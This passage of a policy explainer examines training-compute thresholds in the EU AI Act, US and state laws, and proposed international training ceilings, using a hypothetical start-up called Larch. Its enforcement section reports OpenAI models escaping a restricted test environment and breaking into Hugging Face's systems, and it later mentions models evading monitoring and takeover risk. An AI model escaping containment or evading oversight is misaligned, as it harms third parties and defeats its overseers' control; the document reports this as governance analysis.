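The Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the amount of training compute first, followed by criteria on what the model can do and how many people use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. For models behind AI agents, the Commission advises that the degree of autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive.

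If Larch had skipped the reinforcement learning and stopped at 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but its model had become the standard assistant in European accounting firms, the Commission could still have designated the model as having systemic risk. Larch could request a reassessment once six months had passed, if it had new reasons.

This power is the Act's main answer to the concern that a compute threshold misses dangerous models. Unlike the threshold, it depends on officials noticing the right model. The Commission did not appoint the panel of 60 experts that is supposed to help them until June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

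### What the provider then has to do

Once its model is in the upper tier, Larch must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Serious incidents include theft of the model's parameters, or the model copying them out itself. These duties last for the model's whole life, which the Commission interprets as starting with the large pretraining run. Later versions that Larch builds from the same run count as the same model. Publishing the weights under an open licence frees a lower-tier developer from some paperwork, but gives Larch no exemption.

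Developers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice. Those that choose not to must explain how their own measures meet the law, and can expect more requests for information and model access.

Heim and Koessler regard most of this as a proper use of a compute threshold, since a first filter is meant to trigger notification and testing. The duty to reduce risks could go further than they would like if it required the same safeguards for every model above 10^25 FLOP. They suggest the code should tie safeguards to test results instead.

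### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. Under the guidelines, such a company counts as the provider of a new model only if its change makes a significant difference. The indicative threshold is further training that uses one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

A third of the training compute for Larch's model is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A hospital supplier that fine-tunes the model on medical records with 10^22 FLOP is far below that threshold and takes on no duties as a model provider. A rival that uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must itself notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.

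The rule gives odd results for the largest models. If the original model took 10^27 FLOP to train, another company could use 3 × 10^26 FLOP to modify it, thirty times the systemic-risk threshold, and still fall below the one-third mark. If the original developer has kept its figure secret and the modifier cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the mark at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24, which is a hundred times lower. Leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so the stricter mark may often apply for reasons unrelated to risk.

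The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times higher than the EU's, and a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. Companies had to tell the government about training runs above these thresholds, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of their safety tests. Heim and Koessler describe the general threshold as aimed at future models, since no developer had officially reported a model above it by July 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok-3, the first model above the general threshold, came out the following month.

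The order also required anyone who owned a large enough computing cluster to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted if it stood in a single data centre, had network links of more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or half as many at their 8-bit speed (the order did not specify a number format). At 40% utilisation, such a cluster could reach the order's other threshold, 10^26 operations, in about a month. A hardware threshold has the advantage that the owner cannot dispute what counts as training. It also covers clusters that only run finished models.

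California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept the 10^26 threshold and added a revenue test. The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report when it releases a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a full plan for handling catastrophic risks. The revenue test shields small companies better than a compute threshold does, but a laboratory with billions from investors and no product would escape the heavier duties, however large its training run.

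The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead used a test based on how much a developer had spent on compute. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, a case that the EU's counting rules leave out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test.

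| | Compute threshold | Other routes or tests | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Separate threshold for clusters | Notify government, share test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Commission can designate models below it | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
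| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Publish reports and safety plans, report incidents | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million revenue | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |

Larch, at 1.1 × 10^25, would have no duties under any of the American rules.

Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. But the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, an approval rule should cover far fewer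 models than a reporting rule, because a model covered by mistake would be kept off the market under an approval rule, while under a reporting rule its developer would only have to do some paperwork.

### Should the EU raise its figure?

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered very few models when it was chosen. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributed models with systemic risk to "a handful of companies". By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models that were probably at or above the threshold, and the number has certainly risen since.

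Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns about the technology's dangers, agreed that the number was out of date and supported a revision and a way to rebut the classification.

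The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but moved the criteria for systemic risk to its "de-prioritised" list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

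The EU amended the Act in mid-2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed several other duties. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 and appears not to have changed by early December.

The wording of the Act supports the case for a higher threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler read this as a target that moves with the frontier. In 2024 they placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and described a threshold below that range as "a very cautious approach". The EU's threshold is now below the frontier, although the EU never decided to be more cautious. If the EU had raised it in step with frontier training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year, it would now be around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, higher than California's.

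A model's danger depends on its capabilities, not on how it ranks against other models. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon in 2024, one with the same capabilities can do so in 2026, even if a hundred others are now better. Developers also get more capability from each FLOP every year, which Heim and Koessler list as a reason to lower the threshold. Their reasons for raising it include evidence that the models it covers pose little risk, and the growing number of small companies that cross it. Society may also learn to cope with a capability that once seemed alarming.

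Raising the threshold to 10^26 would be reasonable if the Commission were good at finding dangerous models below it. The Commission could then stop covering companies like Larch by default and designate the exceptions individually. But it has put off work on the criteria and has few people to look for such models. Until that changes, the low threshold is a crude but useful substitute, and the easiest way to help small developers would be to give them a quick, predictable decision when they contest their classification.

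### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. If Larch took in €40 million a year, its maximum fine would be €15 million, more than a third of its revenue.

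Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the rules apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters, and that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission has few staff for enforcement. Its evaluation unit had 36 just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

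Another weakness became apparent in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could act, whatever the models' training compute. The exemption does not cover everything a company does in-house. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models they never release to the public may still fall under the Act. The Commission's guidelines partly support this. Under them, a model counts as being on the market if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that only tests a model, or uses it only for research, may still be outside the rules when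 the model first does damage.

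## The case against training-compute thresholds

The duties in the EU and California depend on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A few weeks before the AI Act came into force, Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that this number is too weakly related to danger to be useful. Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Later critics still cite the paper, though some of its evidence has held up better than the rest.

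### The argument in 2024

When Hooker wrote, neither the EU nor the White House had explained its choice of threshold (10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively). Almost no models exceeded either one, so both rules rested on a belief that more compute would bring new dangers. Larger models do produce more toxic text and leak more of the private data they have memorised, but these effects appear far below 10^25 FLOP. To set a threshold well, a regulator would need to know how much compute produces a particular dangerous ability. Researchers can forecast a model's prediction error from its compute, but they have a poor record of forecasting specific abilities.

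Small models had also begun to beat big ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores by models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker attributes these gains to cleaner data, better training after the pretraining stage and better model designs.

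This comparison is weaker than it looks because it uses parameters, while the legal thresholds are set in FLOP. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about five times as much compute. The comparison still supports Hooker's argument, since a regulator who ranked the two models by compute would have ranked the worse one higher.

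Several of Hooker's complaints were about loose drafting, such as the failure to specify which stages of training count. The Commission's guidelines have since dealt with many of these, but better drafting can't resolve Hooker's other complaints. Under a compute threshold, two models with the same FLOP count look equally risky even if only one has had safety training. The danger of a product also often comes from the tools and other models that a company connects to it, which don't show up in any single model's training compute.

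### Better methods

The compute needed for a given capability falls as researchers find better methods. In image recognition, which has the longest record, it halved about every nine months, a reduction of about 2.5-fold a year, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The research behind this figure ends in 2022 and the gains came in jumps, so it is a rough guide to the size of the effect.

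Suppose that the requirement for language models falls threefold a year. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10^24 in a year and 1.1 × 10^24 in two. In general:

years = log(old compute ÷ new compute) ÷ log(yearly fall)

For a tenfold drop at threefold a year, the answer is 1 ÷ 0.477, or 2.1 years. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | From 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP |
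|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 13-fold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If it took exactly that much, and the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could match it in December 2026 with about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is close to the level of about 10^23 where the EU's lightest duties start.

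The 13-fold row shows the effect of mistakenly using the fall in the cost of running a model instead of the fall in the compute needed to train one. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of getting answers from a model at a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That cost can also fall because chips get cheaper, better software lets one chip serve more users, or companies accept smaller profits.

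A developer can even make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens takes 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If the developer replaces it with a model that scores equally well but has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, each answer takes about a ninth of the compute, but the training run grows to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

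Running costs are also too erratic to serve as a proxy. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research that found the cost of solving problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.2 a year on another.

Small developers may not get the full benefit of better methods either. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates methods that help at every scale from those that help mainly in large models. In its experiments, the first group together gave as much improvement as using up to 3.5 times the compute. The second group made the smallest models worse and only broke even as the models grew. All the models tested were tiny, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a rate of progress measured at the frontier would overstate how quickly a capability comes within reach of a university or a criminal group.

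### Learning from a stronger model

A developer that lacks the best methods can use distillation, which means training on the outputs of a model built with them. The EU's rules for counting training compute allow a lot of this.

Suppose a company has a parent model that took 10^27 FLOP to train. The parent uses 400 billion parameters for each token, so generating a trillion tokens of private training text with it takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a smaller model, with 50 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens including these takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission would count 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25, so it would not presume systemic risk, even though the smaller model learned from one trained with 100 times the threshold. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes the same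 manoeuvre but warns that it may not work, because the Act also allows classification based on benchmarks.

When the EU drafted the Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Counting pretraining compute was therefore a reasonable way to rank models. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training in reasoning. Regulators often leave these out of their compute counts, though the Commission's count includes some of them.

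The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examines how models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could be misused, and finds that campaigns to cause social harm need only modest compute. This is a problem for rules designed around large models. Almost all models of this size fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a developer would have to train even a 30-billion-parameter model on about 56 trillion tokens to reach it.

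Critics tend to overlook that distillation needs a parent model, which somebody had to train with a great deal of compute. A regulator that monitors large training runs should therefore see a capability before copies spread, unless the parent model belongs to a company in another jurisdiction or its developer keeps it for internal use and reports nothing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists training on a stronger lab's outputs as one of three ways for labs with little compute to catch up. The others are copying the leaders' methods and improving algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, though only the last of these could put a small lab ahead.

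### Buying capability after training

Users can also get more out of a finished model by spending more compute on each answer. They can let it reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. In early 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that governments were writing laws that assumed pretraining runs would keep growing, just as companies were turning to this kind of reasoning.

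According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of model capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. But part of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of training that the EU and California both count. The thresholds exclude only the extra compute used while a model answers.

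How much this matters depends on how much extra inference compute can improve a weak model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the user applies enough compute to each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it, but also says that gains level off until researchers find ways past each plateau. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. But the paper also shows that, with better methods, performance has kept rising across a 10,000-fold increase.

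Cost is unlikely to stop anyone. Ten thousand times the compute of a normal thousand-token answer from a 400-billion-parameter model is about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than six hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. That costs about $10 at the rental price Heim and Koessler assume. The real bill would be several times higher because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text, but one determined person could still pay it. Serving a million customers this way would be very expensive, but that wouldn't prevent a misuse that needs only one good answer.

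Legislators can't simply add inference compute to the count. Training compute is a fixed property of a model, while inference compute depends on how each user runs it, so the same model could move above and below the threshold as its use changed. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second, lower training threshold as a partial fix, but still describes inference as a big challenge for training-compute thresholds.

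Ansari would instead regulate the use of models, and rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it. Cloud companies already run the basic technology for fifteen of them, but none of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and further training can remove a model's built-in safeguards. Ansari rates the methods for large commercial providers and counts models on people's own computers as a gap in coverage. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed with five. Monitoring individual queries is also far more intrusive than monitoring training runs.

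Ansari keeps training thresholds as a first screen and says current rules do not address inference. This is slightly overstated, because Biden's executive order had a separate reporting requirement for large clusters, including those that only ran finished models.

### Dangerous models that need little compute

The mechanisms so far all involve a small general-purpose model catching up with a large one, but a narrow model in biology may never need much compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. One H100 could do that much computation in three days.

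A more recent example is ESM3, a family of protein models with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, so a researcher can design and screen thousands of variants without a laboratory. The smallest version is free to download. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compare ESM3's abilities with the seven steps from planning a biological attack to carrying it out. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: designing an agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They admit these judgements are subjective, and they cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

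The paper gives the training compute of the smallest model as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which is almost certainly a mistake. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens the paper reports, the usual formula yields about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and the larger number fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. The correction strengthens the case against compute thresholds, because it puts the smallest model, which anyone can download, more than a thousand times below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and well below the 10^23 FLOP where the lower tier begins.

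Lowering the threshold wouldn't bring ESM3 under the Act's duties. The Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP only if they are general-purpose, and its guidelines tie that term to human language, whereas ESM3 works with proteins. Qureshi and colleagues find this odd, because Annex XIII, which guides the Commission's designations, mentions biological sequences as a type of input. A court could still interpret "general-purpose" more broadly than the guidelines do.

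Biden's order set a special threshold of 10^23 for biological models, and it did not work well. Hooker reports that a model called xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded it sixfold without looking noticeably more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training set. Any compute threshold low enough to cover AlphaFold would also cover ordinary research. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment look far more promising for reducing biological risk, and Pilz and colleagues recommend considering both.

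### Why the largest runs may still matter most

All of this shows that capabilities spread downwards. Defenders of thresholds mostly agree. They care about where a capability appears first.

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of more efficient training. More people can afford a given capability (the access effect), and everyone gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Suppose a new method makes a frontier company the first to reach some dangerous capability. Later improvements bring that capability within reach of a mid-sized firm, and then of a small research group. By then the frontier company has moved on to something stronger, so efficiency alone doesn't close the gap between them.

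Methods improve threefold a year and the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, so the research group's money goes about 4.2 times as far each year. If the group can spend a hundredth of what the leader spends, then by this rough estimate it would reach the leader's present position in a little over three years. That would be a useful warning period, but the calculation assumes that everyone trains their own models. If a company publishes a model's parameters, the capability spreads immediately, and the one-year lag for models on consumer hardware is a better guide to how long governments have.

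Leaders also stay ahead by spending more. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But the gap narrows if extra performance stops being useful for a task. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software had mastered by the early 2000s. If some weapon-related skill has a similar ceiling, followers would catch up and stay level.

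Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the usual example, says that frontier language models have "consistently been those trained with the most compute". This is probably still true of the leading models as a group, since they all come from companies with enormous clusters. It does not hold for the order within that group. Grok 4's very large training run, for example, did not put it clearly ahead of GPT-5. But a threshold of 10^25 does not need to rank the leading models.

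Governments can update the threshold, as defenders also point out, but that solves only part of the problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. Raising the threshold would spare many of their developers from regulation, but it would also exempt more capable models. Hooker's own suggestion, a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models, has the same weakness, because it would stop covering a dangerous model once enough others had used more compute.

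Heim and Koessler think it could help to use "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for the quality of its methods. If methods improve threefold a year, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 would count as about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 terms, which is above the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* similarly divides past gains into those that came from more compute and those that came from better software. But an industry-wide average would be wrong for most companies, and each company keeps its best methods secret.

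Regulators could also designate models one by one, but that power has a gap, as ESM3 shows, and few officials are available to use it.

The most convincing defence of compute thresholds comes from *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which accepts that compute can be a poor guide to risk but says that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies that can test models well. This is hard to dispute for a duty to register, where a mistake does little harm, but it is a weaker argument for the EU's heavier duties.

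### Companies, tests and mixed criteria

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would attach duties to companies instead of models, based on a company's size or its spending on AI research. Many risks arise at the company level, including weak security, a careless internal culture, and a powerful model that staff use for months before anyone outside hears of it. A company cannot escape such a rule by distilling its models or shifting compute from training to inference. The leading companies would also be easy to identify. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, so any plausible threshold would cover it.

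A spending rule would miss a small company with an unusually good idea, as well as most biology labs, and it would cover a large company that spends heavily on harmless systems. Regulators would also have to decide which subsidiaries to count and what qualifies as research. Still, the company is the natural thing to regulate for duties such as protecting whistleblowers or securing model weights, and it is odd that so many of these duties are triggered by a FLOP count.

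Capability tests come closest to measuring what people worry about. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous however much compute was used to train it. Hooker would combine several measures of performance into a risk index, so that an error in one has less effect. But test results depend on how long the testers let the model think and which tools they provide. Someone also has to decide which of thousands of models to test. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because they want regulators to use both.

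*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view. It was written by an expert group whose advice Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024. The group calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and says legislators should decide what a rule is for before choosing its trigger. Different duties might need different triggers, such as compute or the number of users. For instance, reports of harmful incidents after release are most valuable for models that many people use, even if those models took little compute to train. The group also recommends that the law let officials replace a metric entirely, not just change its value. The EU's AI Act partly does this, since the Commission can supplement the compute threshold with benchmarks and other indicators.

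Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that proposals for know-your-customer checks at data centres use compute thresholds to exempt ordinary customers. The thresholds would be hard to replace here, because a cloud provider can count chip-hours but usually doesn't know the customer's research budget and cannot know how capable an unfinished model will be.

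### Perplexity as a replacement

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by a different number, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). If a model gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing the roll of an eight-sided die. Perplexity is e raised to the pretraining loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

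Pachocki proposes limits on new models, not a legal category. Developers would agree on a level of perplexity, alongside other measurements, and commit not to go below it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. As a first step, OpenAI published its pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5.

Unlike FLOP, perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining methods, because a model trained with a better method predicts text better, however little compute the run took. That would answer much of the objection from algorithmic efficiency. But *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises several problems that Pachocki concedes: companies' figures are hard to compare, perplexity has no direct link to any particular danger, nobody knows how low it can go, and it leaves out progress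 made after pretraining. The paper adds that developers could game the measure, since a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called the article a valuable contribution, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The figures in the reply, as reported in Chinese by 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), are the best public evidence of how far capability has diverged from pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model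 first.

Kaplan also thinks that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. The remaining worry is that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

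Leaving out later training may have a large effect. According to Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, open models at a fixed perplexity have still improved about 52% as fast as the open frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the leading closed models behaved the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if a cap gave companies a strong reason to find other ways to make progress.

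If perplexity triggered legal duties instead of training compute, the trigger would reflect better pretraining methods, which a FLOP count cannot, but miss reinforcement learning, which the EU's cumulative count includes. A regulator also could not check perplexity against a cloud provider's bills. It would be more useful as one of the figures a developer has to report.

### Evidence that would settle the question

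The disagreement is about facts that somebody could collect. For each dangerous capability, a regulator would need to know which model showed it first, how much compute went into every stage of that model's training, including the training of any parent model, and how that total compared with other models at the time. It would also help to know when a model trained with much less compute first matched the capability, because the time between the two is the warning period.

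The tests would have to run each model with several inference budgets, or they would miss dangerous capabilities that a model trained with little compute shows only when it uses a lot of compute at inference. They would also have to include randomly chosen models below the threshold. Regulators mostly examine large models today, so they won't find the cases the threshold missed unless someone tests the small ones. If inspectors tested 100 random models below 10^25 FLOP and found none with a given dangerous capability, as many as 3% of all models below that level could still have it, which might be dozens of models.

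Outsiders cannot do this work properly without the developers' own compute figures. The Commission could start by using its new powers to demand information and evaluate models.

If new dangers keep appearing first in the ten or twenty largest training runs, thresholds work as their defenders claim, and the sensible response to distillation and cheap inference is to make better use of the warning time. If cheap copies arrive within weeks, thresholds would still identify the right models, but too late to help much. The case for thresholds would fail if a dangerous capability first appeared in a general-purpose model that was well below the threshold and not derived from a larger model.

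## Limits on the largest training runs, and how they could be checked

The laws described so far require developers to test large models and report on them, but don't stop anyone from training one. Some people think governments should license the largest training runs, or forbid them until researchers know how to control much more capable models.

### Why stop before training

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Its paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a draft treaty against building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

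Their main argument is that some mistakes are permanent. Societies usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people, which works as long as the survivors can correct the error. Nobody could do so if an AI system had permanently disempowered humanity. Many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Governments strictly regulate nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times smaller.

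These percentages are opinions, since nobody has data on human extinction. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because even a 1% risk would be far higher than any government accepts from a power station.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues against relying on tests to tell companies when to stop training, because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. A model that passes may therefore still be unsafe, even though tests can show that some models are dangerous. Aircraft engineers know from a long record of accidents how planes fail, and AI has no such record.

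Waiting also makes the problem harder, because governments would then have to control the use of finished models as well as further training. A model that can do AI research may also find ways to reduce the compute needed for the next one. Scher and colleagues therefore want the limit to apply before training starts.

This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't help in choosing the limit, because the same ignorance that makes tests unreliable makes any figure in FLOP a guess. Al Ramiah and colleagues would adjust the limit using broad tests of capability. Whenever a new model matched an older one's scores with less compute, an expert panel could lower the limit, keeping a wide safety margin.

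### What each figure would stop

Proposed ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them give figures: the two by Scher and Al Ramiah, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

| | Training forbidden above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed forbidden above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
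|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is stricter than their text, which mentions 10^25 FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Scher and colleagues also forbid using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

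A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have prevented most of the well-known models of recent years. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 (the last two are Epoch AI's estimates). People could go on using these models under the draft treaty, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale. Training runs would need approval from 10^22 FLOP. A run of that size costs about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, so university laboratories would routinely need approval.

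The model from Larch, the imagined Rotterdam start-up, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it would be just over a ceiling of 10^25. Larch would need a licence under the two proposals that set the ceiling at 10^27.

No known model was near 10^27 FLOP when Miotti and Aguirre proposed it as a ceiling. If the guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest run of 2026 is right, the ceiling would now stop only the very largest runs. A licensed developer could still use twice as much compute as xAI used for Grok 4.

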